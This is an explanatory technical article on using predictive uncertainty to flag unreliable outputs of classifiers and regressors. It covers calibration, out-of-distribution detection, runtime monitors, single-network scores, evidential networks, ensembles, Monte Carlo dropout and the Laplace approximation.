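# Using predictive uncertainty to flag unreliable outputs of regression and classification models

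## What predictive uncertainty is and what it is asked to flag

Predictive uncertainty is a machine-learning model's estimate of how wrong a single prediction may be. A system can use the predictions whose uncertainty falls below a set limit and hand the rest to something safer, such as a human operator or a second sensor. Test accuracy can't identify which predictions to hand over, because it is an average over many predictions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who cares much more about how reliable her own test result is than how reliable the test is across everyone who takes it.

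### From a bare output to a distribution, an interval or a set

In this example, a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, and a regressor (a model that outputs a number) forecasts wind speed at a wind farm. The invented figures below show what each can output for one input.

| | Classifier | Regressor |
|---|---|---|
| Bare output | cat | 8 m/s |
| Predictive distribution | cat 55%, dog 40%, the other eight classes 5% together | a normal curve centred on 8 m/s, standard deviation 1 m/s |
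| Set or interval meant to hold the truth at least 90% of the time | {cat, dog} | 6.4 to 9.6 m/s |
| One possible uncertainty score | 45%, the probability that "cat" is wrong | 4.6%, the probability that the forecast misses by more than 2 m/s |

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible answer. A predictive set or interval contains only answers whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. An uncertainty score reduces the distribution or set to one number per prediction, to which a threshold can be applied. Higher scores mean less trustworthy predictions. With a standard deviation of 4 m/s, the regressor's point prediction would still be 8 m/s, but its 90% interval would run from 1.4 to 14.6 m/s and its uncertainty score would rise to 62%.

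The regressor's score needed a tolerance of 2 m/s because a forecast of a continuous quantity is almost never exactly right, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as wrong. More generally, the right score depends on what a mistake costs. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) revive a definition from decision theory, in which uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the predictive distribution. If the loss is squared error, this uncertainty is the variance. A logarithmic penalty on the stated probabilities gives the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers. A flat penalty for each wrong label gives one minus the top probability, the score in the table. All of these scores are computed from the model's own predictive distribution, so they will be wrong if that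 distribution is wrong.

Prediction intervals and sets can be reliable on average but unreliable for particular inputs. Their coverage is the share of true values that fall inside them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which has to hold for each input. Suppose a wind farm has calm weather on five days in six, and its forecast intervals contain the true wind speed on 98% of calm days and 50% of stormy ones. Marginal coverage is then 90%, even though the intervals miss the true speed on half of the stormy days, when the forecast matters most. Conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to set the width of intervals, guarantees marginal coverage.

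### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the outcome itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve their epistemic uncertainty about the word, whereas the aleatoric uncertainty about the coin remains until the toss.

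Very different states of knowledge can produce the same predictive distribution. If a coin is known to be fair, the probability of heads is one half. If its bias could be anything, averaging over every possible bias also gives one half.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not matter for a system that must always answer, but it matters once the system can refuse or collect more information. According to the tutorial by CREATIS-MYRIAD (2026), written mainly for medical imaging, a clinician can take high aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that the image is ambiguous and that a different test might help. High epistemic uncertainty is a sign that the model may fail on this patient and that the case would be useful to train on.

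Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the inputs available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the only input is a single measurement. Even the best possible model can't reliably classify points in the overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. Adding a second measurement separates the classes and removes this aleatoric uncertainty, but the model then has a harder function to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises. Similarly, the effect of air pressure becomes noise in a wind forecast that doesn't use pressure as an input.

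Whether error counts as aleatoric also depends on the model. If a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, part of the error will remain no matter how much data is collected. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, finds that one school calls this part aleatoric because no model of that class can do better, while another disagrees because a better class of model could. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise.

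More of the same data does not always reduce uncertainty, even when the uncertainty is ignorance in the ordinary sense. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions. All the training examples come from the first, where the labels are fair coin flips. In the second, one hidden bit, also set by a fair coin flip, determines every label. The task is to predict a label in the second region. Examples from the first region carry no information about the hidden bit, so a million of them leave the uncertainty at a full bit, while one example from the second region removes it entirely.

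Young also analyzes the case where labels are noisy and a small share of the training data comes from the second region. More data then reduces the uncertainty, but very little until the number of training examples approaches one divided by that share. If a condition appears in one training image out of 10,000, the model therefore needs something like 10,000 training images before it learns much about that condition. The proof covers a constructed case and does not measure how common the problem is, but the problem is easy to find in practice. For example, a camera system trained only on clear days will not learn about fog from more images of clear days.

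Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many different things. They count several distinct quantities under each name, and show that the usual formulas for splitting a model's entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic term can give poor estimates of how much uncertainty further data would remove. The two terms are still useful for thinking about the causes of uncertainty, but an "epistemic" label is a weak reason to trust a particular score.

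### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and conditions outside the design

The monitor is the component that reads the uncertainty score while the system runs and accepts or rejects each output. Engineers want monitors to catch three things.

- **A wrong prediction**: the output differs from the truth by more than the application tolerates.
- **An out-of-distribution (OOD) input**: the input is unlike those the training data were drawn from.
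- **A violation of the operational design domain (ODD)**: the system is running outside the written list of conditions under which it is meant to work. In aviation such a list may restrict weather, location and time of day.

An error, an unfamiliar input and a departure from the operational design domain (ODD) can each occur without the other two. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show an image classifier labelling an unaltered test photograph of a frog as a ship, which is an error on a familiar kind of input. They also brighten the test photographs in steps. At the strongest step the classifier is right on only 37.9% of the images, but it still recognises one washed-out cat as a cat, which is a correct answer on an unfamiliar input. A system that locates the runway in camera images during landing might have an ODD that allows the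 aircraft to roll up to 10 degrees to either side. At 11 degrees the aircraft is outside the ODD, but the image looks almost the same as at 9 degrees, and the system will probably still find the runway.

These cases are not rare curiosities. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images. One check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD, and another looked for unusual images by measuring four simple properties such as brightness. Subtracting their published rates from one another gives the share of images with exactly one of the three problems:

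| The only problem with the image | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Outside the ODD limits on position and attitude | 12.5% |
| Flagged as unusual | 11.6% |
| Wrong detection | 12.7% |

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images overall, so well over half of its errors were on images that fell within the checked limits and passed the second check. A more sensitive OOD detector might have flagged some of them. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images supplied for training lay within the ODD's limits, and the team removed the rest before training.

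It is also unclear exactly where the OOD category begins. In the brightness experiment, accuracy falls from 93.7% to 80.4% at the first step and 55.2% at the next. Guérin and colleagues see no objective way to decide whether images that the classifier gets right four times out of five are out of distribution, and they conclude that OOD detection is only a stand-in for finding errors. Where labelled data exist, anyone can count the errors directly, so they think that count should be used to choose between monitors. A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input and accepts every familiar one discards some correct predictions and lets some errors through. OOD detection matches error detection exactly only for inputs that the classifier cannot get right, such as a photograph of a dinosaur when it has no dinosaur class.

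The argument is convincing where there are labels, but labelled test data cover only the conditions that somebody thought to collect, and a deployed system will meet others. The 2026 paper, which shares three authors with the 2022 paper, keeps all three targets and gives each its own monitor. On the runway images, the ODD check, the OOD check and a monitor that reads the detector's internal values each caught errors on 4% to 5% of the images. Together they caught errors on 9.7%, so they often caught different errors.

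An uncertainty score is most directly meant to flag wrong predictions. It may also rise on unfamiliar inputs if the model's output reflects its lack of relevant training data, but this has to be tested by experiment. It is the wrong tool for checking whether the system is within its operational design domain (ODD), because a rule that compares measured roll with a 10-degree limit, for example, needs no uncertainty estimate and engineers can verify it line by line.

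### Calibration is not the ability to find errors

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is not enough for a monitor. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p".

A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for flagging unreliable predictions. Every prediction has the same score, so any threshold either accepts all of them or rejects all of them.

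A second classifier could also be right on 900 of 1,000 inputs but report 99% confidence on 800 of them and 54% on the other 200. If it is right on 792 of the first group and 108 of the second, it is perfectly calibrated too. But any threshold between 54% and 99% rejects the second group, which contains 92 of the classifier's 100 errors. This produces 108 false alarms (rejections of correct outputs) and lowers the error rate among the accepted predictions from 10% to 1%.

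A poorly calibrated classifier can still flag errors well. Suppose the second classifier reported 99.9% and 90% for the same two groups. Its stated probabilities would be badly wrong, but a threshold between them would catch the same 92 errors. Calibration still matters to anyone who sets the threshold from the stated probability, with a rule such as "reject when the chance of error exceeds 5%".

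The always-90% classifier has a counterpart in regression. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery simulate an outcome that varies around a daily mean, with the same amount of noise every day. One forecaster knows each day's mean and centres the forecast on it. Another, which they call the climatological forecaster, ignores the daily mean and issues the long-run distribution of outcomes every day. Both pass the standard check, which tests whether outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point a tenth of the time, below its median half of the time, and so on.

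The informed and climatological forecasters differ in sharpness, the concentration of their predictive distributions. The informed forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.3 units wide and the climatological ones 4.7. Gneiting and his co-authors therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness is not enough to flag bad forecasts either. The noise level is the same every day, so the informed forecaster's intervals are always equally wide. A useful uncertainty score has to vary from one input to the next and be higher where the errors are.

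A proper scoring rule scores a predictive distribution against the actual outcome so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Examples are the logarithm of the probability given to the true class and, for numerical outcomes, the continuous ranked probability score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes the latter as strictly proper, meaning that reporting any other distribution gives a worse expected score.

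In practice, engineers build an uncertainty monitor in five steps. They first get an uncertainty estimate from the model, then correct it using held-out data. Next, they test whether the corrected estimate is higher on errors and on unfamiliar inputs. They then set a threshold for rejecting outputs, which trades missed errors against false alarms. Finally, they build the fallback, which is what the system does when the monitor rejects an output.

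## Estimating uncertainty from a single network

The uncertainty scores that need the least compute come from one trained network, in the same pass that produces the prediction. Some are calculated from the output probabilities, some come from an extra output trained to predict the error, and others measure how far the input lies from the training data. All of them can indicate low uncertainty for an input that looks nothing like the training data, though for different reasons.

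### Softmax probability, entropy and energy

A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest softmax probability as a baseline for detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, and researchers still compare new methods with it. The uncertainty score is one minus that probability.

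Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, also takes the other classes into account. The prediction in the opening example, with 55% on "cat" and 40% on "dog", has an entropy of 0.95 (with natural logarithms). If the classifier instead gave "cat" 55% and each of the other nine classes 5%, the top probability would be the same but the entropy would be 1.68. With only two classes, entropy and top probability rank inputs in the same order.

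Both scores depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The energy score keeps the overall level that softmax discards:

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is −2.1 in the first case and −12.1 in the second. Outputs with higher energy are considered less trustworthy, on the assumption that familiar inputs produce larger logits. The usual training loss does nothing to make this true, because it depends only on the probabilities, which do not change when 10 is added to every logit.

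Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these scores in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 50% is guessing. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, AUROC was 97% for energy and 91% for softmax probability. With photographs of house numbers, the order reversed, at 85% for energy and 89% for softmax. They also trained networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. For those networks, AUROC on house numbers was only 55% for energy but 84% for softmax. A change in training unrelated to uncertainty can therefore make the energy score little better than guessing.

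### Confidence far from the training data

Softmax probability, entropy and energy can all indicate the most confidence where the network had no training data. A linear binary classifier computes a logit z as a weighted sum of the input values and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). An input with a logit of 2 gets 88% confidence. If the classifier has no constant term, multiplying every input value by ten raises the logit to 20 and the confidence to 99.9999998%. If the other class's logit is fixed at zero, the energy also falls from −2.1 to −20, and lower energy is taken to mean a more familiar input. Confidence grows with distance from the learned boundary between the classes, whether or not there were training data nearby.

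Many deep classifiers can become overconfident on inputs far from their training data. Their units are often ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, and a straight line leading away from the data eventually stays within one linear region. From there the logits change at a constant rate, so the top probability approaches 100% unless the fastest-growing logits rise equally fast. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper on splitting epistemic uncertainty by class, includes a warning that uncertainty scores can miss OOD inputs because of this kind of overconfidence in ReLU classifiers. A sensor reading can be arbitrarily far from the training data, for example when it is recorded in millimetres instead of metres, but a photograph cannot because pixel values have limits.

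### Networks that output a mean and a variance

A plain regressor outputs one number and has no probabilities to turn into a score. A mean-variance network has a second output, so that for each input it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which, leaving out a constant, is:

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Here y is the true value. The second term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the first penalises a large σ. If the prediction is off by 2, the loss depends on σ as follows:

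| Stated standard deviation | log σ | Error term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 1.51 |

For a single input, the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Over many similar inputs, it is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. The network therefore learns to predict its typical error for each kind of input without noise labels. Engineers have used a network of this type in a camera system that locates the runway during landing.

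The same loss can also make the predictions worse. The gradient that corrects the mean is proportional to the error divided by σ², so for the same error it is 16 times weaker at a σ of 4 than at a σ of 1. A network that assigns a large σ to a difficult group of inputs early in training will then be slow to learn to predict them. Overfitting can instead make σ too small. If the network has memorised its training examples to within 0.5 but misses new ones by 2, it will predict a σ near 0.5 for both.

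The Gaussian can also be the wrong shape. If a turbine is equally likely to produce 0 or 10 units of power, depending on whether it has shut down, the best Gaussian has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so it peaks at a value that never occurs.

The most serious limit for a monitor is that the loss is computed only on training inputs. Two networks with the same training loss can therefore output a σ of 1 and a σ of 100 for the same input if it is unlike the training data. For example, a wind-speed network trained on ice-free data may learn to output a small σ when readings are low. If ice then slows the instrument, the readings drop, and the network may output a small σ for a forecast that is badly wrong. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) reports that aleatoric uncertainty, the kind such a σ is trained to capture,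 did not increase on inputs unlike the training set, but that epistemic uncertainty, which was estimated separately, did.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression does without the bell curve. The network outputs a value q that the outcome should fall below with a chosen probability τ, and training minimises the pinball loss:

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

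With τ at 95%, the loss is 0.95 for an outcome one unit above q and 0.05 for an outcome one unit below. Raising q slightly reduces the loss for each outcome above it by 19 times as much as it increases the loss for each outcome below it. The two effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above q, which makes q the 95% quantile. A second output trained with τ at 5% gives the lower end of a 90% interval, and the interval's width can serve as the uncertainty score.

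These intervals can be lopsided, which suits outcomes such as delays, which are often short and occasionally very long. But the two outputs can cross, putting the 5% quantile above the 95% one, unless the designer prevents it. Like the mean-variance network, quantile regression can also be unreliable away from the training data, because the pinball loss constrains the interval only at training inputs and its width elsewhere is extrapolated.

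### Distance from the training data

Other methods directly measure how far an input lies from the training data. They compare features, the values that the network computes in one of its later layers, because distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel can change most of its pixel values.

The Mahalanobis method computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. The uncertainty score of an input with features h is its squared distance to the closest class:

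min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ converts distances into standard deviations. A point 3 units from the class mean is 3 standard deviations away in a direction where the training features have a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 standard deviation away where theirs is 3. Mahalanobis distance assumes that every class forms a single elliptical cloud of the same shape. A nearest-neighbour score drops this assumption and uses the distance to the k-th closest training example, but it requires storing the training features and searching through them. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour score took 0.51 to 0.66 milliseconds per image, against 0.20 to 0.36 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.15 to 0.20 for softmax probability.

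On the house numbers, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 94% and nearest neighbours 93%, compared with 89% for softmax. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, nearest neighbours were only slightly ahead of softmax, at 88% to 87%, and Mahalanobis distance was below both at 85%.

Distance-based scores fail when the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as feature collapse. Training only requires a classifier to keep information that helps separate its classes. If a cat-and-dog classifier relied only on muzzle length, it would give a fox the same features as a dog with an equally long muzzle. The distance between the two would be zero, and no formula applied to those features could tell them apart. Some training methods may make this worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that centre loss,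 an extra training term that pulls the features of each class towards one point, harms OOD detection.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent collapse through two changes to the network, described in *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models* (Xue, Chung and colleagues, 2026). Spectral normalisation of the hidden layers keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs. A Gaussian process replaces the output layer, and its variance rises with distance from the training examples in feature space.

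Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its own input. If the correction can stretch distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, then two inputs one unit apart will still be at least 1 − c apart after the block. Distinct inputs therefore cannot collapse to the same point, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c at 0.5, two inputs one unit apart are only guaranteed to be at least about 0.001 apart after ten blocks. The argument also depends on the residual structure, so it does not apply to every architecture.

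On two datasets, Xue and colleagues found that SNGP predicted about as well as methods that use several networks or repeated passes. It needed less computation, and they judged its uncertainty estimates more consistent across familiar, shifted and out-of-distribution inputs.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses similarly regularised features but keeps the ordinary softmax output. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and treats low density as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty, and it uses softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. If the network was trained on handwritten digits, a digit halfway between 1 and 7 should have high density and high entropy, while a photograph of a shoe should have low density whatever its entropy. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cautions that the epistemic estimates of such single-pass methods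 are sensitive to architecture and training, and that these methods do not represent multi-modal epistemic uncertainty, which arises when several different models explain the data.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over distributions, so that it can distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin of unknown bias. For each of K classes it outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, which cannot be negative. The standard version then computes:

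αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, u = K / S

The numbers αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible set of class probabilities. The prediction pₖ is its mean, and u is the uncertainty score. With two classes and no evidence, α is (1, 1), both predictions are 50% and u is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, α is (50, 50) and both predictions are still 50%, but u is 0.02. The score should therefore distinguish strong evidence that the classes are equally likely from a lack of evidence.

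A regression version outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Its usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the mean, β / ((α − 1)ν).

The evidence is supposed to act like a count of relevant observations, but the training labels don't specify how much evidence each input should have. The loss rewards correct class probabilities, and a penalty with weight λ pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards the flat one. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the optimal output for a broad class of such losses. In the common case, it is αₖ = 1 + pₖ/λ, where pₖ is the true probability of class k.

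The total evidence is then 1/λ for every familiar input. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the total is 100 and u is 10/110, or about 9%, whether the network learned from a thousand images or a million. The choice of λ in effect sets the uncertainty for these inputs. As λ approaches zero, the evidence grows without limit and the distribution shrinks to a single point, which would mean no epistemic uncertainty.

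Experiments by Shen and colleagues support this. When they trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size, test accuracy rose but the epistemic score stayed almost constant. The supposedly aleatoric score changed with λ, although label noise cannot depend on a training setting. They then varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values always improved detection of OOD images. In their explanation, training raises S on familiar inputs, and detection works when S stays lower on unfamiliar ones. Since −log S has the same form as the energy score, they regard evidential networks as energy-based OOD detectors rather than as measures of epistemic uncertainty.

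*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same negative conclusion for classification, regression and counts. It also points out that tasks such as OOD detection need only relative scores that are higher on less familiar inputs. A monitor with a threshold fitted on test data needs little more than such scores, so the theoretical objection does not rule out evidential methods. But in the *probly* benchmark (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), these methods did worse than an ordinary single network at selective prediction and were among the worst at detecting clearly unfamiliar images.

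In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the evidential approach but give up part of the original claim. They show that the evidential output can be read as a form of Bayesian updating in which evidence acts as extra observations. They accept that the score does not fall to zero with unlimited data, and they attribute it to "distributional uncertainty", which is uncertainty about the class probabilities for an input when the network's weights are taken as given. The score does not include uncertainty about the weights, because an evidential network has only one set of them.

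In support, Liu and colleagues show that u rises along with two standard measures of distributional uncertainty as images become more corrupted, while the disagreement among several networks changes differently. All three measures come from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink in proportion to 1/S for large S, so their agreement mostly follows from the formulas. The detection results are stronger evidence. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the team's revised method scored 93 on a measure where 100 is perfect, against 79 for the original evidential network, although its results varied by about 6 points between runs. On CIFAR-100 it scored 85, below the 88 of an earlier variant.

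Evidential learning can be defended more modestly as a useful heuristic and a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, without claiming that it measures knowledge. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) takes this view and applies the method to search-engine clicks. It uses early stopping and a term that spreads out the distribution to keep it from shrinking to a point. This position is defensible for a monitor if someone checks the proxy against real errors.

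Shen and colleagues propose a fix that still needs only a single pass at prediction time. They train several networks on different subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The spread no longer depends only on the penalty weight, and the epistemic score falls as the data grow. On CIFAR-100, networks trained this way clearly outperformed the classical evidential methods. However, the method requires training several networks instead of one.

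### A single-pass method from 2026

Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping, the method that Choi and colleagues propose, assumes no particular distribution and works for both classifiers and regressors. It writes the target as a magnitude R times a direction d, where d is a vector of length 1. The network predicts both parts, and its uncertainty score is:

u = R̂ × | ‖d̂‖ − 1 |

The hats mark predicted values. The score measures how far the predicted direction's length is from 1. Suppose a classifier represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and sees images equally likely to be either. Squared-error training pulls its output towards the average, (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. With a magnitude of 1, the score is 0.29. A penalty in the loss also pulls the length towards 1 without forcing it there, so the shortfall remains visible.

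The paper proves that the prediction error is at least u × (1 − ε), where u is the score and ε is the error in the magnitude relative to the error in the direction. When ε is small, a large score therefore guarantees a large error, but the error can also be large when the score is small. For example, if the network outputs exactly (0, 1) for a cat, the length is 1 and the score is zero, yet the answer is wrong. The proof also gives no reason to expect the length to drift away from 1 on unfamiliar inputs, although it did in a small test on the curve y = x³.

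The experiments covered two regression tasks. One estimated depth from small indoor photographs, with random noise of varying strength added at test time. The other used proprietary factory data to predict the shape of holes etched in semiconductor wafers, with 1,375 training samples and 4,596 test samples. The table gives each method's average error and the rank correlation between its uncertainty scores and its actual errors, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no correlation.

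| Method | Depth: rank correlation | Depth: average error | Wafers: rank correlation | Wafers: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.14 | 0.124 | −0.18 | 4.79 |
| Repeated passes with random units switched off | 0.26 | 0.119 | −0.06 | 6.56 |
| Several separately trained networks | 0.47 | 0.123 | 0.12 | 4.68 |
| Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping | 0.54 | 0.149 | 0.76 | 5.40 |

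The wafer result is striking because none of the other scores helped much in finding bad predictions there. But it comes from one private dataset, and four of the paper's six authors work at Samsung, which funded the research. The method also makes larger errors than the group of separately trained networks, by about 20% on depth and 15% on wafers. Its intervals are too narrow. On the depth task, a band of three standard deviations contained 92% of the errors after rescaling, when it should contain 99.7%.

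For OOD detection on CIFAR-10, the basic method averaged an AUROC of 85% over six sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 88% for plain softmax probability. Training with mixup raised the method's AUROC to about 90%, but it also raised that of the nearest-neighbour score, an older distance-based method, to about 93%. The new method took 0.19 milliseconds per image, roughly the same as softmax probability and about a third of the nearest-neighbour time.

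## Estimating uncertainty from several models or repeated samples

Many different networks can fit the same training data but might give different predictions for a new input. A single trained network can't show this variation, so ensembles and sampling methods produce several predictions for each input and use how much they differ as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. These methods need more memory, more computation or both.

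### Averaging over the models that fit the data

Bayesian statistics has a rule for combining all these possible networks. It starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over the weights θ before any data arrive. The training data D turn it into a posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

Weights that make the training data more probable gain posterior probability. The prediction for an input x is the average over all possible weights, each counted by its posterior probability:

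p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose only two networks were possible. The first has a posterior probability of 70% and gives "cat" a probability of 90%. The second has a posterior probability of 30% and gives "cat" a probability of 20%. The Bayesian prediction for "cat" is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%.

For a network with a million weights, the integral has a million dimensions and no exact formula. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and averages over samples from it. Each sample needs its own pass through the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) drew 500 sets of weights to compute their scores. When trained on only 500 handwritten digits, their Bayesian network reached 93% accuracy, compared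 with 84% for an ordinary network, so averaging can improve accuracy when data are scarce.

Running several models or repeated samples usually takes too much computation for small devices. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, timed a small image classifier on an ARM Cortex-A72, an embedded processor. The ordinary network processed a batch of ten images in 0.75 milliseconds, while a variational Bayesian version with 30 samples took 1,196 milliseconds. Part of the gap arose because only the ordinary network ran as tuned, compiled code. Without tuning, it took 6.9 milliseconds, so 30 passes at that speed would still take about 207 milliseconds.

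### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces the integral with an average over a few complete networks. Engineers train M networks separately on the same data, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. At prediction time all M networks process the input, and the system averages their probabilities:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ

An ensemble of M models needs M times as much training, storage and computation as a single model. Predictions also take M times as long if the members run one after another, but separate processors can run them in parallel.

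An ensemble can estimate uncertainty because many different sets of weights fit the training data. Networks trained from different initial weights tend to agree where the data determine the answer and often differ elsewhere. Training does not enforce this disagreement, and a handful of networks may not represent the whole posterior. Klein needed about ten networks before the predictions stabilised on a noisy sine curve.

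### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on. The system passes the input through the network T times with different units set to zero, then averages the outputs and measures their spread.

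This needs only one network, and a network that already has dropout layers needs no retraining. Computation grows T-fold.

Gal and Ghahramani derived Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation to Bayesian averaging. The approximation is crude, and *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) notes how hard it is to argue that the samples come from a true posterior. One reason is that their spread depends on the dropout rate. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a single weight and outputs 10 without dropout. With a dropout rate of 20%, it outputs 0 in a fifth of the passes and 12.5 in the rest, because dropout scales up the surviving units to preserve the average. The standard deviation is 5 whether the weight was learned from ten training examples or ten million, whereas a true posterior would narrow with more data. Larger networks can learn weights that reduce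 the spread on familiar inputs, but someone still has to choose the dropout rate.

In Klein's sine experiment, MC dropout did not raise epistemic uncertainty outside the training range, apart from a single peak with one type of unit. In segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that MC dropout marks large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors.

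### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation takes one network trained in the usual way and estimates how far its weights could move before the fit to the data becomes noticeably worse. Near the trained weights θ*, it treats the log-posterior as quadratic:

log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ* | D) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The matrix H is the curvature of the negative log-posterior at θ*. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. Higher curvature means that the data constrain the weight more tightly.

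For a model with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, which would take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Engineers therefore often apply the method only to the last layer. If that layer connects 512 features to ten classes, it has 5,120 weights, and its full covariance matrix takes up about 105 megabytes. Matrices that ignore some of the correlations between weights need less memory.

At prediction time, the earlier layers run once and only the small last layer needs repeated sampling. A regressor doesn't need sampling because its output is a weighted sum of the features h, so its epistemic variance is hᵀH⁻¹h.

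The Gaussian describes only networks close to θ*, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can be very different solutions. The last-layer version is also vulnerable to feature collapse, like the distance-based scores. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feature collapse on regression tasks with known true uncertainty. Spectral normalisation, which counters collapse, raised the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that use a single network's features, including Laplace. It made no difference to deep ensembles or MC dropout, whose estimates come from disagreement between models.

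### Ensembles inside one network

A packed ensemble combines several narrow networks that together need about as much storage and computation as one wider network. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, and four members with 50 units in each layer also have 4 × 50 × 50 = 10,000 weights per layer. Engineers train the members together, and one pass produces all four predictions. Each member is half as wide as the original network, so it may be less accurate on its own.

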